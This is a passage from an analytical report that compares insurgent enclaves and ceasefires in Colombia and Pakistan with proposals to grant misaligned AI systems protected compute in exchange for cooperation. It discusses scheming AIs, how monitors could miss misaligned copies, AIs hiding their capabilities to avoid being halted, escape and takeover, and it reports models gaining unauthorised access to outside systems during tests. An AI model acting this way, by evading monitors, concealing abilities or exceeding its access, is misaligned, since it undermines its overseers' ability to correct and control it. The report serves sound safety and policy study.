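Evidence about motives is slightly better. Rosvold and colleagues compared disasters inside conflict zones with disasters elsewhere in the same country. They found that rebels were more likely to declare ceasefires just after a disaster, especially where the rebels provided education. They argue that rebels may want time to regroup and keep public support. But rebels who want to help survivors could also declare ceasefires, and the study does not establish that the groups came back stronger.

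Clayton and Sticher's *The Logic of Ceasefires in Civil War* examines written ceasefires from 1990 to 2019 and divides them into three classes, as summarised in PeaceRep's *PA-X Data featured in new analysis of ceasefire design and effectiveness*. A cessation of hostilities only stops the fighting, a preliminary ceasefire adds some way of checking compliance, and a definitive ceasefire deals with the substance of the dispute and with demobilisation. If a single battle death counts as the end of a ceasefire, almost 70 per cent of cessations of hostilities ended within three months, compared with about half of preliminary ceasefires and 30 per cent of definitive ones.

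This pattern does not prove that monitoring made ceasefires last longer. Parties that are close to peace are more willing to accept inspectors and discuss demobilisation, and their ceasefires would probably last longer anyway. A change within one conflict is therefore useful evidence. *Ceasefires as bargaining instruments in intrastate conflicts* (Sticher 2021) describes such a change in Sudan, where the government and southern rebels signed a weak ceasefire in 2002. New fighting nearly ended their talks in early 2003. They then added a verification and monitoring team, and the stronger ceasefire lasted until the peace agreement of 2005. However, the two sides may also have become more committed to the talks after nearly losing them.

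Local ceasefires in Syria are a closer parallel to an enclave. According to Yamada's literature review, a 2023 study by Lundgren, Svensson and Karakus found that violence was more likely to fall when the agreements included steps for carrying them out. The Swat agreement of 2008 had no such steps.

A ceasefire is not necessary for a later settlement. *Ceasefires* (Clayton, Mason and colleagues, 2025) compares nine peace processes, including Colombia's negotiations with the FARC from 2012 to 2016, in which the two sides agreed to a bilateral ceasefire only after settling the main issues. In the Philippines, the government and the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a Muslim separatist group, agreed to a ceasefire very early and reached a settlement after long talks. In Syria, several approaches failed. The lack of a ceasefire in the Caguán therefore cannot by itself explain why the talks there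 failed.

Bara and Clayton (2023) argue in *Your Reputation Precedes You* that armed groups judge a state partly by its conduct in other conflicts in the same country, and are more likely to cooperate if it has a reputation for cooperation. If they are right, the attempt to close the Putumayo camp could make later agreements in Colombia harder to reach.

### Whether the territory or something else explains the result

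The Colombian truces of 2023 and 2024 are a useful test of whether armed groups need ceded land to grow. President Petro's government suspended operations against several groups at once without confining any of them to a set area. *‘Total Peace’ paradox in Colombia* (2024), by ACLED, an organisation that records political violence, compares Petro's first 27 months in office with the previous 27 months. Violent events between armed groups and the security forces fell by 28 per cent, but violence among the groups rose by 40 per cent. Armed groups were active in more than 580 municipalities, 43 more than before.

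The truces did restrain some groups. The ELN and state forces clashed 11 times during their year-long ceasefire, down from 67 the year before. But the ELN used the ceasefire to revive its operations in the departments of Chocó and Cauca. According to ACLED, most groups had been expanding since 2020, so the truces cannot have started that expansion.

Burns (2026), in *Ceasefire as Subsidy*, argues that the truces amounted to a subsidy for the groups because they had no verification or limits on recruitment. He reports that the groups' membership rose by 23.5 per cent in 2025. This figure supports his argument less than it seems to, because much of the growth came after important truces had ended. The ELN's truce expired in August 2024. The government suspended its ceasefire with the Clan del Golfo in March 2023, yet that group added nearly 2,300 members in 2025, more than any other. The Clan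 claimed to be keeping its own ceasefire, and some experts told ACLED that parts of the army were reluctant to fight it, so low military pressure may have helped it even without an agreement.

These truces and the TTP's recovery after 2021 are good evidence that a group can grow without ceded territory. Ralito shows that a small zone does not guarantee restraint. A large zone can serve its purpose, as the clearance of Cartagena del Chairá did in 1997. Fundación Ideas para la Paz records another clearance that November, in the rural district of Santa Ana in Antioquia, to free two foreign election observers and a Colombian official kidnapped by the ELN. The ELN handed them over in front of 60 journalists.

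We cannot tell from these cases how much the size of the Caguán zone mattered, because the zone was also the only one of these grants with full withdrawal and no general ceasefire. Its size probably mattered most to the civilians who lived there, since a camp for fighters does not usually put whole towns under an armed group's courts.

Outside verification was neither necessary nor sufficient for success. The guerrilla camps of 1989–94 had little of it, and killings continued even though the OAS had a mandate at Ralito. Verification can still help, but it has to begin early. Burns notes that when Petro's government suspended operations against the Estado Mayor Central, a force of FARC dissidents, it promised only to ask the United Nations for verification later. EUAA's *'Total Peace' Plan* reports that the Clan del Golfo process had no verification mechanism until a pilot in five municipalities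 in September 2025. It also cites a finding that groups changed their methods during the talks to hide the effects of their violence. When nobody is checking, a fall in recorded attacks can therefore make groups seem more restrained than they are.

A refuge abroad also weakens a government's control over a truce, because the government cannot retake the refuge. Fazlullah lost Swat in 2009 and rebuilt in Afghanistan. ACLED reports that the ELN and FARC dissidents similarly depend on Venezuela as a safe base. The Pakistani cases suggest that such a refuge can replace an enclave, but they offer less evidence of how a group would use an enclave if it had no refuge elsewhere.

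The group's intentions are much harder to separate from its strength. According to Khattak's review for the Combating Terrorism Center, Pakistan made unwritten deals with two groups in the tribal areas in 2008. Lashkar-i-Islam, in the Khyber district, quickly broke its deal. Faqir Muhammad's faction in Bajaur reportedly agreed not to attack the security forces if they left it alone, and Khattak does not report a similar collapse. Both deals were unwritten, so their informality cannot explain the difference, but the leaders' aims, the local balance of power or the terms might.

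A group's actions before it gets any protection are better evidence than its promises. Quintín Lame and, to a lesser degree, the CNEB took such actions before their camps opened. Burns gives another example, an ELN splinter group that handed over weapons in 2025 after regional talks in which several steps depended on concrete action. Such actions are hard to fake, but a losing group may take them because it has no better option. They therefore help predict whether a group will disarm, but do not show whether it has changed its aims.

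### The selection of strong groups

These cases are hard to compare mainly because governments do not grant territory at random. A strong group can demand a large area and refuse inspectors, while a weak one may ask for a camp. Suppose that ten strong groups would each grow by 40 per cent whatever the government did, and ten weak ones would each shrink by 40 per cent. If the strong groups got large zones and the weak ones got camps, the average change in group size would differ by 80 percentage points between the two arrangements, though neither had any effect.

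Cross-national research suggests that governments often make truces at unusually bad moments. Clayton, Nygård and colleagues (2022), in *Costs and Cover*, argue that parties are more likely to accept a ceasefire when the war is doing them more harm, for instance because the violence is intense. Williams and colleagues found that a conflict in which violence had been stable was more than five times as likely to intensify in the two weeks before a ceasefire. Both sides may fight harder to improve their position before the truce begins, and heavy fighting may also push them towards it. Some of the calm after a truce would therefore probably have come anyway, and a group strong enough to win a truce may keep growing whatever the terms.

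Hanson's truces are subject to a different selection bias. He finds that governments typically offer them when they have little at stake in a conflict or face short-term international pressure to reduce violence. How a remote rebel group behaves when the government can ignore it is a poor guide to how a group fighting for the capital will behave. His finding that truces weaken rebels could therefore be right for Nagaland but too optimistic for the Caguán.

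Comparing the FARC at different times does not solve the problem, because the group's strength, its intentions and the terms had all changed by 2017.

Buner is the best test of a truce's own effect, because villagers there had driven the Taliban out in 2008, the year before the truce. The comparison is imperfect because the Taliban were stronger by April 2009. Still, officials disbanded the local militia during the truce, which removed a defence that had worked in 2008.

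## What these cases can and cannot say about granting an AI protected compute

Suppose a company finds that one of its AI systems has goals nobody intended. People can't easily shut it down, or they could but want help that it will only give willingly. They might offer it protected compute, meaning computing resources that they promise not to inspect, reclaim or switch off, or to do so only on agreed terms. The system would get something like an enclave, and people would hope for its cooperation in return.

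Several researchers have proposed bargains with AI systems, though most would attach more conditions than this. They draw on examples from trade, wars between states and, in one footnote, a besieged city. None of the proposals below is based on the record of insurgent enclaves, so the comparison is this report's own.

### Proposals for bargains

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damage. They mean future systems that are at least as capable as humans and pursue their own long-term goals. In one of their examples, people give an AI computing power to use as it wishes, and the AI invents a vaccine for them.

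Their argument starts from a prisoner's dilemma. A company may now delete or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own, so the AI has reason to resist and people have reason to strike first. In their model, attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 5,000 to the attacker and nothing to the victim. Mutual attack is worth 1,000 to each side, and mutual peace is worth 3,000. Each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer mutual peace to mutual attack.

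Salib and Goldstein considered giving AI systems only a right not to be switched off, which is close to granting protected compute and asking nothing in return. They concluded that this right would not reliably prevent conflict. People would still make the AI work for them, and the AI would obey only if it got more than the 1,000 it could expect from fighting. People would need to get more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. Both sides can get enough if there is 5,000 to divide, but not if there is 3,999, so a modest change in the assumptions can remove the peaceful outcome. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right, especially if they expected the AI to grow stronger.

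Trade does better in the model because both sides gain from every exchange. If each side earns 3 per exchange, each has more than 5,000 after 1,667 exchanges. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. That is true only if the traders are patient. With these payoffs, a side must value each exchange at over 99.94 per cent of the one before for even an endless series to be worth more than 5,000. An AI that expected its developer to replace it within months might not be that patient, although it could also trade many times a day.

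Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, by Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, concerns weaker systems. A schemer is an AI that mostly does what people ask while secretly working towards its own goals. It is "early" if it has at most about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. An early schemer has poor prospects without a deal, because its developer will soon replace it with a more capable system that may not share its goals.

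Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, would ask such a system to reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and report security flaws. The company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. The AI could spend it on computing power or a favourite cause, if this was harmless. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people could check whether the AI had done what it agreed to do.

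Nardo, in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, describes similar deals with a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* also proposes delaying payment until a much more advanced future, when checking an old system's conduct should take very little effort. These deals don't require the AI to have feelings. Alexa Pan, who studies them at Redwood, told Transformer for *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that an AI only has to act as if it can make deals.

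These terms resemble Colombia's disarmament camps more than the Caguán zone, because the AI must act before it receives most of its reward. An unconditional grant of protected compute would be more like the Caguán zone.

### Objections

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) argues that trade protects people only while they have leverage. Suppose people need a fifth of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI that does not care about them may still leave them that much if it would lose 30 per cent of its output without their cooperation. If it would lose only 10 per cent, it will leave them less, unless they could also do it harm worth more than another 10 per cent of its output. Mohseni assumes that both kinds of leverage shrink as AI becomes more capable.

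Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails if people have nothing to offer an AI. They think human work could stay valuable even after AI surpasses people at every task, because an AI might gain by concentrating on what it does best and leaving the rest to humans. Mohseni answers that this work must be worth more to the AI than the resources people need, a condition that is much harder to satisfy.

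The threat of punishment also has to be credible. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes a misaligned AI that needs zinc, which humans own. The AI will buy the zinc if stealing it would bring sanctions, but people will impose sanctions only if doing so harms them less than the theft. If revoking a grant of compute would harm people more than the AI's theft, the AI would therefore have less reason to keep trading. Pastrana, by contrast, could still close the Caguán zone.

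*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, which builds on the Redwood proposal, sorts payments by how freely an AI can spend them and how much lasting influence they bring. Payments that offer a lot of both seem the most likely to help an AI attempt a takeover, and protected compute would usually be among them unless someone limited its size or use. The paper also raises the idea closest to an enclave, an "AI sanctuary" where schemers that had escaped from laboratories could retire with an allowance. According to the paper, deals may be useful only briefly, if at all, because they are unnecessary while people can control a system and may be worthless after a sudden jump in its abilities.

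### How compute differs from land

Compute is easier to measure than land. The owner of a data centre can count the chips, meter the electricity, set a limit and disconnect the machines from outside networks. Colombia's army, by contrast, had to watch the roads and rivers around the whole Caguán zone.

People can still be wrong about whether machines are isolated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the AI company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 records, and found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August. Because of those instructions, the cases are weak evidence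 that an AI would try to leave an enclave, but they are better evidence that its owners could fail to notice a gap in the boundary for months.

In other tests, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off in both sets of tests.

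Unlike a guerrilla, an AI can also be in two places at once, so one copy could behave well on protected machines while another ran elsewhere. Taking back the machines would then not end the threat, just as retaking Swat did not stop Fazlullah from rebuilding in Afghanistan.

Copies of an AI also make it harder to know whom a deal binds. Redwood acknowledges that it is unclear how to make an AI that accepts a deal in one conversation keep it in others, and suggests training the AI on documents about the deal. Pakistan had a similar problem in South Waziristan, where Abdullah Mehsud refused to join Baitullah Mehsud's agreement.

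Outsiders would find it harder to see what an AI did with protected compute than what the FARC did in the Caguán zone. The FARC left trenches and an obstacle course behind, and residents could tell visitors about abductions. An electricity meter shows that machines are busy but not what they are doing. However, the clearest harm from the Caguán zone fell on the people who lived there. Nobody lives in a data centre, so protected compute would have no equivalent harm unless the AI ran other systems that could suffer.

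An AI could also grow stronger much faster than a guerrilla army such as the FARC, which took nearly two decades to become a large force. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Reviewing an AI's protected compute every 90 days, the length of the Caguán zone's first term, might therefore be too slow.

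An AI may also have different aims. The FARC wanted to govern Colombia, and the Taliban in Swat wanted to impose their own law. An AI might want neither power over people nor recognition from them. Redwood thinks some systems would need fairly little to be satisfied, for example because they cared about their own well-being or a cause such as animal welfare. Mohseni's most pessimistic result instead assumes that an AI can always use more resources to pursue its goals. Governments had years of an insurgent group's conduct to judge it by, while a company might have to make an offer to a system only months old.

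Finally, the party making the offer may lack the authority to keep its promise. Colombian law authorised Pastrana to clear territory for talks. A company could promise to leave a data centre alone, but a government could seize the centre or the company's later managers could change their minds. Some proposals would use resources from the far future as payment, but *A taxonomy of barriers* argues that nobody alive today can reliably commit those resources.

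### Capped and uncapped grants

The bargaining model's condition on shifting power helps distinguish a capped grant from an uncapped one. Suppose an AI has a 0.10 chance of prevailing if people try to take back control now, and each side would lose 0.05 of what is at stake by fighting, whoever wins. People should refuse any grant that raises the AI's chance by more than 0.10, unless they get something else in return. The figures in the table are invented to show how the condition works.

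| | Capped grant | Uncapped grant | Uncapped grant in return for work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's chance of prevailing afterwards | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Least the AI will then accept | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Value of the AI's work to people | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| What people end up with | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| What people get by acting now | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| People's better choice | Grant | Act now | Act now |

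In the last column, the work would have to be worth more than 0.20 to justify the grant.

If people can easily switch a system off, they lose little by doing so now, and granting it protected compute makes sense mainly for what they get in return. When switching it off is hard, they have more reason to bargain but may also find it harder to enforce a cap on its compute, just as the Colombian government found it hard to inspect the Caguán.

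A cap on the number of chips may not be enough. If the AI's software became twice as efficient every three months, the same chips would do sixteen times as much work after a year. Small grants can also add up. Salib and Goldstein like the idea of an AI acquiring compute one unit at a time, because courts can enforce small contracts. If each contract raised the AI's chance of prevailing by 0.01, no single contract would break the condition, but thirty would raise the chance from 0.10 to 0.40. Pakistan tolerated a similar series of small advances in Swat and Buner.

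Trade has an advantage over those concessions, because people receive something for each unit of compute they give up and can use it to protect themselves. Redwood's deals aim for this by having the AI help people make its successors safe. Granting it compute in return could leave people in a stronger position overall, much as the Colombian state gained on the FARC after 2000 by building up its own forces.

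Mohseni also models people's choice between halting a more capable AI and letting development continue. Halting can leave both sides worse off than a credible promise about how to divide resources later, but that promise would have to bind a system that might eventually outthink whoever enforced it. Mohseni therefore recommends building such commitments while people can still halt the AI, because terms agreed later would reflect its greater power.

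### What verification would require

A promise never to inspect the machines would rule out most verification, so a grant would need agreed terms for inspection and shutdown, and a record of where copies of the system were running. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes using due process to reconcile AI rights with safety, which suggests one way to write such terms. The terms on privacy would be difficult to write. Redwood thinks technical guarantees of privacy during negotiations would make people's promises more credible, but any such guarantee would also limit what an inspector could see.

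Present methods for ruling out misalignment are not good enough to support much confidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This is a serious problem for a grant of compute, because more compute could remove the capability limits that made the models seem safe.

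The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it redacted nothing. METR had much better access for a later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outside inspection is at least possible at several companies, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). An inspector of protected compute would have to deal with both company secrets and an AI that might try to mislead them.

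The monitors must be independent of the systems they watch. In another part of Mohseni's model, misaligned versions of an AI spread if their expected punishment is smaller than the share of resources that well-behaved versions leave to people. If monitors catch half of the misaligned versions, and each one caught loses 30 per cent of its resources, the expected punishment is 15 per cent. Misaligned versions would then still spread if well-behaved versions left 20 per cent to people. Detection gets worse if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, because some of them may be misaligned too. The committee that monitored the North Waziristan accord also lacked independence.

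Mohseni finds that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, even a well-meaning one may have reason to hide its abilities. A grant that ended automatically at a capability threshold could therefore make capability harder to measure. A better rule for ending a grant would also consider the system's conduct and how much it still depended on people.

Checking an AI's conduct years later, as Redwood suggests, is a reasonable way to decide whether to pay it. It is much less useful when the AI is already using the compute it was granted, because people need to discover a violation while they can still respond.

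### The case for offering something

There is still a good case for bargaining. An AI that expects people to delete it whatever it does has little reason to behave well, and Salib and Goldstein point out that threatening further punishment adds almost no deterrent. A party with something to lose may cooperate. Gul Bahadur seems to have kept the peace with Pakistan for years for this reason, but he continued to fight in Afghanistan. A deal with an AI would therefore need to protect people other than its developer.

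An offer may also produce useful information. One commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* suggested treating an AI's acceptance of a deal as evidence that it had been scheming, which researchers could study. Researchers would learn less from acceptance about whether the deal had changed the AI's behaviour, because a weak system with no better option might accept almost any terms, as some of Colombia's smaller guerrilla groups may have done.

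AI systems have reason to doubt people's promises. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* notes that people routinely lie to AI systems in tests and have extensive control over what those systems see and believe. An AI could reasonably suspect that an offer was another test. Lukas Finnveden has proposed that companies publish policies stating when they intend to be honest with their systems. His *Being honest with AIs* adds that people who feel morally bound by a promise have another reason to keep it.

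Broken promises could make later offers less credible. Bara and Clayton's argument about states' reputations somewhat supports this concern. An AI trained on news reports could learn about a broken deal with an earlier system even more easily than a Colombian guerrilla could learn about the closure in Putumayo. Redwood wants companies to build a record of keeping their word, including through deals that pay an AI as soon as it shows an improvement in its behaviour, where it can do so immediately.

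These arguments support paying an AI more strongly than they support giving it protected compute. Money in escrow or a donation to a cause would also give the AI something to lose, and a company could withhold either one without retaking anything. If the payment had to be compute, the company could start with a small metered allowance and increase it only after the AI had done something the company could check. Pastrana, by contrast, ceded the Caguán first and sought conditions later.
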